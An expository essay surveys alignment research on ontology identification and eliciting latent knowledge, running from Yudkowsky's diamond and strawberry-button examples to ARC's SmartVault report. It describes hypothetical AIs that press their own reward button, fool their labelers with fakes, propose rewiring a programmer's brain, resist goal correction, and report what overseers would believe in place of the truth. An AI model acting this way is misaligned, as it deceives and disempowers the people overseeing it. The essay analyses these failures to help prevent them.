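Suppose the machine has managed to replace the concept of carbon atoms with that of nuclei. It then notices that most carbon nuclei have six neutrons but some have eight. Carbon with eight neutrons, called carbon-14, forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but is heavier. The programmers had never heard of neutrons, so nothing they said determines whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count.

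Yudkowsky's definition of a carbon atom allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14, but his structural description of carbon requires six particles of each kind, which excludes carbon-14. He probably didn't intend either one to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Someone choosing a technical method for finding carbon can easily decide such a question by accident.

With diamonds the answer seems arbitrary, so Yudkowsky gives a parallel case where it matters. Someone who has met only human beings and rocks can divide everything into persons and non-persons. Then she learns about chimpanzees. She may know all the relevant facts, such as that they can plan and feel empathy but have a smaller frontal cortex than ours and no recursive language. She still has to decide how much to care about them. If she redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, her definition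 will include or exclude chimpanzees, whether or not she was thinking of them when she wrote it. He concludes that rebinding a utility function decides questions of value.

De Blanc's averaging also settles such questions. A chimpanzee matched half to "person" and half to "animal" would get the average of the two categories' values, even if nobody thought that was right.

Only part of rebinding is a question of value. A map from carbon atoms to nuclei with seven protons is wrong whatever anyone thinks about carbon-14. Yudkowsky suggests that one could separately study how to rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope, or how to make sure that the new goal includes at least carbon-12. A machine could then try to recognize the remaining edge cases and ask somebody about them. ARC's later version of the problem leaves such cases aside.

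The usefulness of this separation depends on what the machine does with the concept. A machine that only describes what it finds may rarely encounter edge cases. But a machine that maximizes the amount of diamond looks for the easiest thing to make that counts as diamond, so a small mistake at the edge of the concept could determine everything it makes. A later LessWrong discussion, *implications of automated ontology identification*, raises a related difficulty about learning concepts from data. If identifying concepts correctly requires an understanding of human values, a procedure that works from a limited set of examples needs some source for that understanding.

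### Asking the programmers

When the machine finds two candidates for "diamond" in its new model, it can ask the programmers which one they meant. On Arbital, Yudkowsky prefers this to having the machine treat the choice as another uncertainty and maximize a weighted average, especially when the two candidates call for different plans.

However, the rule about asking the programmers is part of the machine's goal system, and "programmer" is also a concept from the old model. If that model described programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the new one contains only quantum fields, the machine may not be able to find anyone to ask. The tutorial considers this serious because a failed rebinding could disable the mechanism meant to correct failures.

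A designer could avoid the concept by specifying a channel, such as counting whatever someone types on a certain keyboard as an answer. That survives any change in physics, but it makes the goal depend on sensor data again, and the machine could make the keyboard produce whichever answer is easiest to satisfy. If the designer instead specifies the people, they can use a different keyboard or a new webcam, but the machine has to find them in its model. Yudkowsky thinks a design will depend on one or the other, and that the designer should state which.

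Programmers may be easier to find than diamonds, because they have a special relation to the machine. He suggests that the machine could look for the agents that caused its code to exist. He would also want a proof that the machine had no incentive to influence the result of this search. It should treat which things its goal refers to as a fact about the past, which it cannot change.

Even if the machine can find the programmers, they have to understand its question before they can answer it. People who know only about atoms can't say whether carbon-14 should count until someone explains neutrons to them. To explain the difference in terms they already have, the machine needs a translation from its model into theirs. It can't get that translation by asking them, though asking can settle an edge case once most of the translation works.

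Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks that people are more likely to avoid this problem in practice than many other problems. The programmers might be able to read the changes to the machine's model as fast as it makes them. Most changes might leave some levels of the model unchanged, or come with a definite relation between the old model and the new one. A machine that runs on fixed, known algorithms could have a representation that never changes suddenly.

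A more basic objection, from an unsigned comment under the Arbital article, is that nobody would seriously define "programmer" by hand in a fixed ontology. A machine would learn from its perceptions what the word refers to, and it could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. More likely, its beliefs about who the programmers were would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter suspects that the problem as told comes from the choice of diamond as the example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition themselves. According to the commenter, everyone agrees that writing the definition by hand would fail for the goals that matter. The commenter does grant that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

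This is a good reason not to read AIXI-atomic as a forecast of what anyone will build. Yudkowsky would agree with part of the objection, since the tutorial counts ontology identification as another reason not to write utility functions by hand. But the objection assumes that the machine has learned the right concept. A machine learning "programmer" or "diamond" from perceptions could instead learn a concept that covers anything producing the same perceptions, including a photograph.

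## Teaching a concept with human labels, before 2021

If nobody can write a definition of "diamond" that still works after every change in a machine's world-model, programmers can try showing the machine some diamonds instead. Much of machine learning already works this way. People label examples, and a program searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. This avoids the risk that a definition ends up referring to nothing, but many different rules fit the same labels, including one that predicts how the person who supplied them would label each example.

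### The strawberry and the button

In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. Two people teach it what a strawberry is. User1 chooses objects, some of them strawberries, and places them in view. User2 watches and, whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal, presses a button to label it as a positive example. After training, the AI can produce objects of its own.

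Using two teachers makes it easier to see how a label comes about. A farm grows a strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, User2 sees it and decides that it is a strawberry, and her finger presses the button. The teachers mean the strawberry, but the label records only the last event in this chain. Several concepts would separate the positive examples from the rest about equally well:

- objects that come from strawberry farms;
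- objects that make User2 think she sees a strawberry;
- any chain of events that ends with the button going down.

Once the AI acts for itself, the concepts may no longer apply to the same things. The AI could make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool User2, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button. If it checked, it would count either one as a success because the button was pressed. A third person with an override button would only add another step, and the AI could fool or bypass that person too.

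### Errors in the labels

So far the concepts fit the labels equally well, but Yudkowsky argues that the later links in the chain should fit better, because people make mistakes. For example, User2 might slip on a banana peel and accidentally label a scarf as a strawberry. The banana peel helps explain that label, which no fact about strawberries can do.

In a made-up example, User1 presents 1,000 objects. Ten are wax strawberries that fool User2, and on two other occasions she slips on a peel and hits the button. A rule based on real strawberries gets 12 labels wrong. A rule based on what User2 believes gets only the two slips wrong, and a rule that also accounts for peels on the floor gets none wrong. A later link carries the information from the earlier ones, since a strawberry's shape affects the button through User2's eyes and brain, but a concept of the fruit alone carries no information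 about the peel.

Yudkowsky concludes that, for a sufficiently intelligent AI, the best classifier of the labels will always pass through User2 and anything else that might press the button. "Always" is too strong for a finite set of examples, because all three rules fit perfectly if User2 makes no mistakes. A learner that prefers simple rules also won't adopt a theory of banana peels because of one slip, since treating the scarf as an exception is simpler. The argument holds only if the errors are regular enough to predict. Human errors often are, and Yudkowsky's proposed toy experiment has a simulated User2 who makes regular mistakes. Careful labeling can therefore make the concepts fit the labels equally well, but it can't make the strawberry concept fit better than the others.

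The failure may also come late. An AI that understands fruit but not people can't form a concept of User2's beliefs, so it learns the concept of strawberries and passes its tests. It can form the other concept only once it has learned enough psychology, possibly long after people have stopped checking for the failure.

Yudkowsky considers three kinds of remedy. One is to keep the AI close to its examples, so that it buys the same brand of strawberries from the same supermarket. Another is to have it ask its teachers which concept they meant. It would have to describe a hypothetical case rather than run an experiment. If it showed User2 a plastic strawberry to find out whether plastic counts, she would press the button, wrongly indicating that it does.

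The last remedy is to forbid the learner from using a rule that depends on its model of User2. The AI might still learn such a rule indirectly, by defining a strawberry through properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a description of what fools User2. Yudkowsky suggested some countermeasures, such as forcing all inferences about User2 into one part of the model, or stopping the concept from growing more complex once the AI has learned it well enough. He thought the problem did not look impossible, and that researchers could start on it with the machine learning of the time.

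*Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* applies the same metaphor to teaching human values by example. The AI should use the examples to look for whatever people are pointing at.

### An earlier version from 2001

Yudkowsky's design document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) already contains much of this worry. The concept to convey is "Friendliness", roughly behavior that benefits people and does not harm them. Yudkowsky expected programmers to get it partly wrong, so he wanted the AI to treat the content of its goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, and the programmers' statements as evidence. He called this external reference semantics.

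Its purpose is to make the AI accept correction. Suppose an AI has three goals that it regards as correct by definition, and its programmers want to delete one. The AI predicts that it would then pursue only two of its three present goals, so it has a reason to stop the programmers. If it instead regards the goal they want to delete as a possibly mistaken description of what it should do, it has a reason to listen to them.

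In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is 90 percent sure that some action X is Friendly. If X is Friendly, the programmer will say so with probability 0.8 and will wrongly deny it with probability 0.0001. If X is not Friendly, the programmer will say that it isn't with probability 0.9 and will wrongly approve it with probability 0.01. In the remaining cases the programmer says nothing. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmer approves a Friendly X in 72,000 and an unfriendly X in 100. Approval therefore raises the AI's confidence to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86 percent. Even silence raises it from 90 to 95.24 percent, because the programmer is more likely to speak up when X is not Friendly.

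The document also describes the failure that the button illustrates. In one of its dialogues, a programmer explains that the AI has misunderstood its goal. The AI concludes that its real goal must be to maximize the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and it proposes to rewire his brain. Yudkowsky also warns that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough, because unless designers are very careful, the "goals" will become stand-ins for whatever signals can change the probabilities.

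External reference semantics is partly an earlier form of the finger problem, but it lacks the argument about fitting labels. In the 2001 version, the programmers tell the AI that they know what Friendliness is and that their statements are reliable evidence of it. Yudkowsky admits that this is circular. If the AI has an independent reason to distrust the programmers, nothing they say about their own reliability can remove that reason. In the strawberry example, by contrast, the AI has to learn the connection between the label and the thing from the labels themselves.

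The older design would handle the banana peel well. An AI with separate variables for "strawberry" and "button" can attribute the slip to the peel without changing its concept of a strawberry. But the labels don't determine what the "strawberry" variable stands for. If it stood for "User2 thinks this is a strawberry", the AI could explain the slips equally well and the labels given to the wax fruit better.

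### Three neighboring problems

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers posed three other problems that overlap with this one. Each takes something different as given.

Jessica Taylor and three colleagues at MIRI included "generalizable environmental goals" in their 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked how to create a system that robustly pursues goals defined by the state of its environment rather than by its sensory data. The question assumes that the designers know which state they want but have a learning system that receives only sensory data. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, gives the example of an AI meant to cure cancer. Its teachers show it healthy patients, but it receives a pattern of pixels. He asks for a demonstration in which an algorithm has a causal model of its surroundings, can learn concepts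 at any level of that model, including sense data, and pursues the real goal even though it is able to fool its own senses.

In his 2020 pointers problem, John Wentworth assumes that people care about latent variables in their own world-models, such as whether a friend is happy, and not just about what they observe. The problem, which involves no training, is to find which functions of which variables in the environment or in another agent's world-model correspond to those latent variables. There may be none, because a person may care about something that doesn't exist, as with the believer who loses her faith.

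In his work on model splintering, also from 2020, Stuart Armstrong takes a concept or reward function that works in one imperfect model and asks what happens to it in another, where features that used to go together may separate. De Blanc's ontological crisis and the discovery of carbon-14 are both examples of model splintering.

In the strawberry example, the environmental-goals question is how to give the AI the goal of having fruit on the pedestal rather than a picture of fruit on its webcam. The pointers question is what in the AI's world-model, if anything, corresponds to the teachers' idea of a strawberry. Model splintering matters when someone grows strawberry flesh in a vat and the old examples no longer settle whether it counts as a strawberry.

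A solution to the first problem alone would not stop the AI from pressing the button. The button and User2's brain are also parts of the environment, so an AI whose goal is to get the button pressed has an environmental goal, though the wrong one. An answer to Wentworth's question would identify the right goal, at least until the AI's model changed. None of the three questions, as posed, includes the finger argument's reason for expecting training to favor the labeler over the thing labeled.

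### Information that nobody can check

Christiano (2020) gives the same reason in work on answering questions. *Inaccessible Information* starts with a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. People can check its predictions against what she says. The model may also represent her thoughts in detail, because they help explain her words, but nobody can check a report about her thoughts.

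Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it themselves, using other accessible information if necessary. He also counts information as accessible if the simplest model that supplies some accessible information supplies it too, which he calls transfer. For example, a model trained to forecast the next day might also forecast the next month. He calls all other information inaccessible. Transfer is of limited use to people who can't tell whether it has worked, since a false answer about Alice's thoughts may look just like a true one.

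*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* restates the problem for a world where people have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' motion many days ahead. They would not learn anything about gravity from its accuracy alone.

Christiano is concerned about competition. He compares people who can act only on accessible information to a company that bases all its decisions on tests of easily measured quantities. Such a company would use up its customers' goodwill and let its code become unmaintainable. An AI with a simple, measurable long-term goal could use everything it knew to pursue that goal, while people might be unable to learn from their own AI which plans were good for them.

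The obvious approach is to reward a model for correct answers where people can check, and for plausible, consistent answers where they can't. A model that has learned only to predict Alice's words would fail this test, because it has no ready-made account of her thoughts. A model would pass if it either translated what it had inferred about her thoughts into words or worked out, for every question, which answer its trainers would score highest. Christiano calls the first, honest strategy the *intended policy* and the second the *instrumental policy*. Asked whether Alice is really happy, a model with the instrumental policy gives whichever answer the questioner would find most believable.

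Answering honestly may save a model little work compared with working out the truth and then working out what to say instead, because an honest model also has to decide which true statements to make, how precisely, and with what caveats. The instrumental policy does at least as well in training once the model understands its trainers, and better wherever the truth looks wrong to them. Christiano saw no obvious way to get the intended policy. In his earlier proposal, iterated amplification, people answer hard questions with the help of AI systems and then train new systems on the results. He doubted that this would be enough on its own.

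### Reusing the model of humans

Christiano (2021), in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, applies the argument to an ordinary training set. The model receives video of the past few days and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People supply the training answers by looking at what happened. Suppose the model later predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice. Its developers would like it to say so if they ask.

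Christiano describes two models. The *intended model* consists of a world-model and a translation between that world-model and natural language. The *instrumental model* has a similar world-model but also represents how people produce the training answers, and uses this to predict the answer they would give. If the blackmailer has deceived the people who supply the answers, the instrumental model repeats their mistake. ARC's report of December 2021 calls the corresponding question-answering components the direct translator and the human simulator.

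He gives two reasons to expect training to produce the instrumental model. The first is that the instrumental model may be much simpler than the intended one. A world-model good enough to forecast events around people already contains a model of people, including how they use words. To answer a question, the instrumental model only has to find where in its world-model a person enters an answer into the training set. The intended model needs its own rules for connecting words to the world-model, and specifying the meaning of a whole language takes a lot of information. Some of that information is redundant, because the world-model already includes people's knowledge of the language.

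Christiano illustrates this with description lengths. The world-model takes about a trillion bits. The extra machinery for answering takes 10,000 bits in the intended model and 1,000 in the instrumental one. If a learner halves the weight of a hypothesis for each additional bit, the instrumental model starts with 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the intended one. The figures are made up, but since both models include the world-model, the instrumental model has the advantage whenever its extra machinery takes fewer bits.

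The second reason, as in the strawberry example, is that the instrumental model reproduces the training answers even when they are wrong, so with enough data it is favored however simple the intended model is. Suppose that the questions have yes-or-no answers, that people get 1 in 100 wrong, and that the instrumental model predicts every error. The intended model then needs about 0.08 extra bits per answer to account for the errors. Even if it began with an advantage of 10,000 bits, it would lose it after about 124,000 answers.

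Errors in the labels are enough to defeat an honest model in the long run. If the labels are perfect, Yudkowsky's argument favors neither the honest model nor one that simulates a human, but Christiano's first reason, reuse of the model of people, suggests that the honest model could still lose.

### A remedy in three steps

Christiano sets aside an existing idea called imitative generalization and proposes a remedy for a single network that does both the modeling and the translating. The first step is meant to remove the instrumental model's advantage in simplicity. The network gets two outputs, or "heads", on one shared world-model. One gives the intended answer and the other the human's answer. Learning then has two stages, which he describes as if a program filled in the network at random:

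1. Specify both heads and half of the world-model, without the facts about how people answer questions. This costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Fill in the rest of the world-model, including the people, but accept only versions in which both heads agree on a training set of reliable answers.

Christiano supposes that if the people in the world-model could be any people at all, only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ would use language correctly, the same as the chance of specifying the intended head at random. The condition in the second stage excludes all the others, so that stage takes 10,000 fewer bits than *N*/2. The total is *N* + 1,000 bits, the same as for the instrumental model. The learner specifies the language and uses it to narrow down the people, instead of getting the language from them.

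That only makes the two models equally simple, so the second step is meant to favor the intended one. Besides the usual "simple" labeling process, in which a person just answers, there is a "complex" one that uses recordings, many people and help from AI systems. Some of the training data consist of cases where the complex process corrects an error in the simple one. The first head must match these corrected answers, so it can't just predict what the simple process would answer.

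A model could still learn to predict the complex process, which is a better-equipped version of the third person with the override button. Christiano proposes making this process harder to predict, which he thinks plausible because a model would struggle to simulate AI systems as large as itself. He assigns 1,000 bits to a head that predicts the simple process and 2,000 to one that predicts the complex process. An intended head paired with a simple one takes 11,000 bits and saves 10,000, for a total of *N* + 1,000. Two complex heads total *N* + 2,000. A complex head paired with a simple one also has a higher total than the intended pair, provided that requiring its two heads to agree saves less than 1,000 bits. Christiano calls the assumptions behind this comparison somewhat heroic.

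The third step deals with the remaining errors. Labels can contain errors as long as the model can't identify them. If a chair is hidden from both the people and the model, the resulting miscount does not favor the instrumental model. Christiano suggests that people compare pairs of answers and add a comparison to the data only when they are confident that one answer is better. He admits that he has no clean proposal for this step.

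One reader asked why the two heads wouldn't become identical. Christiano had already conceded a version of this point in his post. Training could satisfy the condition by making one head a copy of the other, or by building the intended head into the world-model, so the method can at best offset the complexity that the intended head adds. He also expected that almost none of the specifics would hold up.

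Another reader doubted that there is any "real" answer for the intended model to give, since people set up the exercise and judge it by their own purposes. Christiano replied that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But everyone grants that people can be mistaken or manipulated, so predicting what they would say is different from answering honestly. If intruders enter a data center and alter the surveillance logs, "no one entered" is false in any ordinary sense. The reply is enough for cases like this one, but it leaves open what a model should say when the words are ambiguous.

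### Two world-models again

A further post by Christiano from 2021, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, gives the human a world-model too. In that model, *s* is a possible history of the world and *O*(*s*) is what the person would observe in it. A function called Answer takes a question *q* and a probability distribution over histories and returns an answer in words. For instance, it might turn a distribution about a cat into "there was until recently, but it probably left just now." Given observations *ω*, an idealized person answers with

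HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | *O*(*s*) = *ω*)).

The person first infers what probably happened and then puts the result into words. In the four-node vault, someone who sees a picture of the diamond infers that it is there with probability 0.96 and says yes. This person has made no mistake in reasoning. More careful labeling would catch careless mistakes, but it can't correct an answer that is reasonable given everything the person can see.

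The machine that detected the flicker assigns a probability of 0.2. The function Answer would turn this into "probably not", but it accepts only distributions over the histories in the person's model, and the machine's model may contain different things. Using Answer therefore requires a map from the machine's model to the person's. De Blanc's map φ has the right form. A model that predicts human answers needs no such map, because it already includes a model of the person and can use it to predict what that person would say.

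## The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano's 2021 posts describe a model that answers honestly, a model that predicts human answers, and the need for a map between two world-models. That December, he and his colleagues published a report that combines these ideas in a single training problem. In it, they try one solution after another and look for a case in which each fails.

### The vault and its reporter

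The owner of the SmartVault can't work its actuators well enough to protect the diamond from a skilled thief, so the AI system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good. People can follow some action sequences step by step, but others are far too complicated. One of those might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a picture of the diamond, and the predicted video would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

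Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into a video. They add a second output, the reporter, to the part that does the inference. The reporter takes a question in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and returns an answer. If the answers were honest, the people who rate the plans could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without needing to understand how the diamond had disappeared.

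In the report's most detailed version, the network summarizes a situation as a list of numbers, its latent state. One part predicts the latent state from the earlier video and the planned actions. Another infers it from the later video as well, and a third turns the latent state back into video. Training penalizes the network for any difference between the prediction and the later inference, and for assigning the real video a low probability. The reporter receives only the question and the latent state. To train it, people watch a whole episode, ask a question they think has an unambiguous answer, and grade the reporter's reply. The latent state has to contain enough to reconstruct the video, so a reporter could recover the video from it and ignore everything else.

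People can't grade answers about plans they don't understand, so the obvious strategy is to collect training data while a weak AI operates the vault and anyone can tell from the video and the actions what happened. The weak AI may sometimes tamper with the camera, but only in ways that people would notice. The developers hope that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

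### Two procedures on two Bayes nets

To see how this could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the human each have a Bayes net, with different nodes. The predictor fixes the nodes for the earlier video and the actions, infers a joint probability distribution over all the others, and reads its forecast of the later video off that distribution. The human sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers the nodes of the human net from them, and answers a question from whichever nodes it concerns. Two reporters could then give the same answers in training:

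| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | The predictor's inferred distribution over its nodes | Only the earlier video, the actions and the predicted later video |
| Computes | Each human node, as a function of some of the predictor's nodes | What a human would infer about every human node from that video and those actions |
| Outputs | An answer based on what the human should believe | An answer based on what the human would believe |

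For example, the human net may have one node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have one node for each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), whose value is whatever is at that position. The direct translator goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, checks which of the human node's values covers that position, and sets the node to that value.

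When the predictor is uncertain, the translator adds up probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor assigns probability 0.05 to the diamond being somewhere in the vault, 0.15 to it being in the robber's pack and 0.80 to it being abroad. The human node gets these three numbers, and the translator answers that the diamond is very probably gone. The human simulator works out what a viewer would conclude from the predicted video, without using the position nodes. The video shows a diamond because the robber has put up a screen with a picture of it. If a viewer would be 99 percent sure that the diamond was in the vault, the simulator answers that it is there.

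Even in this example, translation takes more than looking up coordinates. A robber's pack moves around, so the translator needs other nodes to locate it. The example also makes translation easier by letting a position node have the value "diamond". If the nodes held only atoms, the translator would first have to recognize a crystal.

Christiano and colleagues have no precise account of what the translating functions should be in general, or even why they should exist. Their intuition is that each net predicts well because its parts correspond to something real. The translator should combine these correspondences to go from the predictor's net to reality, and from there to the human's net. De Blanc made much the same assumption in 2011 when he argued that two models of the same reality should resemble each other.

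### Why the training answers don't separate them

In the episodes with the weak AI, people understand what happened, so what they would believe is the same as what they should believe. Both reporters therefore give the answers that the graders expect and get the same loss, which measures how badly a model's answers fit the training data. Gradient descent adjusts a network step by step to lower its loss, so nothing in the data leads it to one reporter rather than the other.

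The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when a more capable AI operates the vault and finds a plan whose effects people can't determine from the video and the actions. The human simulator then reports that all is well, so a plan that fools people gets a good rating and a reassuring answer. Adding the reporter would not stop the search from choosing such plans.

Friedl and colleagues describe the same problem in a more ordinary setting. A company trains a model to classify code as correct or incorrect, using a human engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. The model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. The two predictions differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

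If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, for the reason given in Yudkowsky's finger argument. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for what they call an evaluation simulator, which predicts the verdict of whatever grades the answers, human or not. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that gets the best possible score will be an evaluation simulator. The mistakes must be learnable because an agent can't gain from a random slip it has no way to predict.

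Christiano and colleagues assume perfect labels. They argue that training could still produce the human simulator, and that a method that favored the direct translator on perfect data would still favor it if the labels contained few enough mistakes. With 10,000 examples, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would probably mean no mistakes. A billion examples would require a rate of about 1 in a billion.

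They suggest several ways to get the rate down or live with it:

- Developers could penalize an answer only if people are confident that some alternative is better.
- An AI critic could point out how a human judgment might be wrong, so that people withhold judgment in doubtful cases.
- Developers could look for the few examples that do most to push the reporter toward simulating humans, and relabel them or throw them out.

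The last suggestion needs some situations in which the two reporters are known to disagree, and these are hard to find. Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about errors than Yudkowsky was, but they don't test any of these methods.

### A game of proposals and counterexamples

They organize their search for a better strategy as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
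2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead.
5. The builder may reply that the breaker's story is inconsistent or implausible, or that training would find the good reporter after all.

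If the reply succeeds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The players can leave details vague as long as they can fill them in on request, much as mathematicians do in an informal proof.

To win, the breaker has to show that the reporter gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a concrete question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, even though the model knows the right answer. A case where a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake would count, but not one where the thief replaces its atoms with other carbon atoms one by one over many years, because it is unclear whether that is theft.

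Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows", but they list signs of it. One is that some feature of the model's computation reliably correlates with whether the diamond is present, and that this correlation helps the model make better predictions. They think their counterexamples so far are clear enough not to need a definition.

A counterexample in this game has to be consistent and physically possible, but not likely, so pointing out that real networks aren't Bayes nets doesn't answer the breaker. Christiano and colleagues expect real networks to do something like inference in a Bayes net at least some of the time, and they see no reason why messier reasoning would make an honest reporter easier to train. It might change the size at which a method starts to fail. They imagine a method that works for tidy nets with up to a billion parameters and for messy networks with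 up to a trillion, because only part of a messy network would be one coherent model.

They are this strict for two reasons. A method that works on systems about as capable as people might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. Strictness also makes research faster, since rejecting a strategy on paper takes less time than running an experiment.

The method doesn't show that a rejected strategy would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues would use many of the strategies they reject if someone handed them a powerful AI tomorrow. They would train a variety of reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. Surviving the game doesn't prove that a strategy works either, because the breaker may only have run out of ideas.

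Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. After the report came out, the Alignment Research Center published a post that restates proposals by several other people, including John Maxwell, and gives one or two counterexamples to each.

### Labels from the person who operated the vault

The problem with the easy cases is that all the labels come from people who know only what the video and the actions show. The builder's first improvement is to get labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then supplies the labels.

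An operator has an advantage over an observer because it is easier to carry out one's own trick than to guess someone else's. Suppose that a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of three at random and checks for each has only a 3% chance of including the right one, and otherwise concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer would therefore get most of these episodes wrong, while the direct translator would get them right whenever the predictor had detected the trick.

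The breaker replies with a reporter that does more inference than any observer but uses the same human net. It checks for all one hundred weaknesses and finds number 9, because the operator's trick, however clever, consists entirely of things humans understand. Checking everything a human might think of could take impossibly long, so the breaker requires only the best inference the reporter can make from the predicted video.

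If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look normal despite the operator's attack, it has presumably identified the weakness that makes the attack work, so a reporter with similar abilities can identify it too. If the predictor has missed the attack, the direct translator also gives the wrong answer. So no episode in the training data still favors the direct translator.

The two still give different answers when the vault's AI uses something that isn't in the human net. In the report's example, the AI exploits a fact about transistors that people don't know to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator reports tampering. The other reporter looks for an explanation in human terms, finds no sign of tampering, and reports that the diamond is safe.

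Christiano and colleagues grant that no human operator could have planned such an attack. An operator could only have hit on it by accident, and would then have been as surprised as everybody else. A reporter that predicts how this surprised operator would label the outcome still says that the diamond is safe, although one might expect it to notice that something is wrong. They add that the best explanation might be that somebody had killed the operator and a more intelligent AI had taken over. The reporter would never have met such an improbable case in training, so nobody can tell how it would respond.

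### AI systems that help people learn

If the remaining problem is what people don't understand, the builder can try to teach them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for all the ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. AI assistants could do much of this work and explain the results. A better-informed operator could then use the fact about transistors to correctly label the episode, which a reporter that only makes the best use of the old human net would get wrong.

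The assistants might themselves be untrustworthy. Proposals such as debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are meant to prevent this by splitting a task into smaller and smaller parts until people can check each one directly. Christiano had spent some time on the weaknesses of these proposals, but the report assumes that they all work, so the assistants do their best and describe their findings honestly.

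The breaker replies that there is no reason to expect gradient descent and people to learn the same things with the same amount of computation. Gradient descent found the predictor's net because that net forecasts well, while people change their own nets in steps they understand. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could take far more computation to train. Developers with only enough computation for the first would have a predictor that relies on things they can't yet learn. The bad reporter then does its best inference in the best net that people could have learned to understand with the available computation.

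This counterexample depends on Christiano and colleagues' requirement that any solution be competitive, meaning that it uses only a little more computation than training the same system without safeguards. They impose this requirement because they expect somebody to build the system without safeguards if the safe one needs much more computation. With unlimited resources, the assistants might eventually teach people everything that the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that a builder could defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can use similar resources to learn whatever gradient descent can learn, but they don't see how anyone would show this.

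Both attempts replace the evaluator with a better-informed one, and both times the breaker responds with a reporter that simulates the new evaluator. Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent among all agents with optimal training performance may produce an evaluation simulator.

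The proof is short because it assumes that honesty and simulation lead to the same behavior in training and that the training strategy looks only at this behavior. Such a strategy can't exclude either one. But gradient descent finds some networks more readily than others that behave the same on the training data, and developers can add their own preferences. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on training behavior alone, but it leaves open whether ordinary training would happen to find an honest reporter.

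### Imitative generalization

The theorem does not apply if the evaluator never makes mistakes. An evaluator who knew everything the predictor knows would come close to this, at least on questions that the predictor can answer. Imitative generalization tries to create such an evaluator by using gradient descent to choose what people should believe.

In a standard illustration, every husky in a set of labeled dog photographs happens to be standing on snow. A network trained on these photographs may learn to call a dog a husky if the lower half of the picture is white, and would then mislabel a husky on grass. Even people who had never heard the word "husky" would find it much more plausible that it means a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Imitative generalization searches for a description that people find plausible and that helps them label the known photographs correctly. People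 then use the description to label new photographs.

In the vault, the description is a change to the human Bayes net. If *h* is a proposed change, the search looks for the *h* with the highest value of

log P(*h*) + Σ log P(later video | earlier video, actions, *h*).

The first term is how plausible people consider the change. The second, summed over all episodes in the data, measures how well people would forecast the video if they accepted *h* and had AI assistants. Nobody could test millions of changes on real people, so a model learns to predict how they would do. A human operator then adopts the best change, runs the vault with it and labels what happens.

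The search uses about as much computation as training the predictor would have. If it works, people get the best net that gradient descent can find with that much computation, instead of the best one that science can find. A reporter limited to what people could have worked out on their own would then get some of the labels wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider imitative generalization even more speculative than using AI assistants, but they again assume that the technical difficulties can be overcome.

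### The best model may have no diamond in it

The search may replace familiar parts of the human net instead of only adding to it as hoped, so people might learn how transistors behave but no longer know what a diamond is. Nets are scored on how well they forecast video, and the one that forecasts best may have no node for diamonds or robbers. It might also keep a node labeled "diamond" but change what the node stands for, which Christiano and colleagues consider at least as bad, and worse if nobody notices. Because of this problem, called the ontology mismatch, people who adopted such a net could forecast the video very well without being able to say whether the diamond was there.

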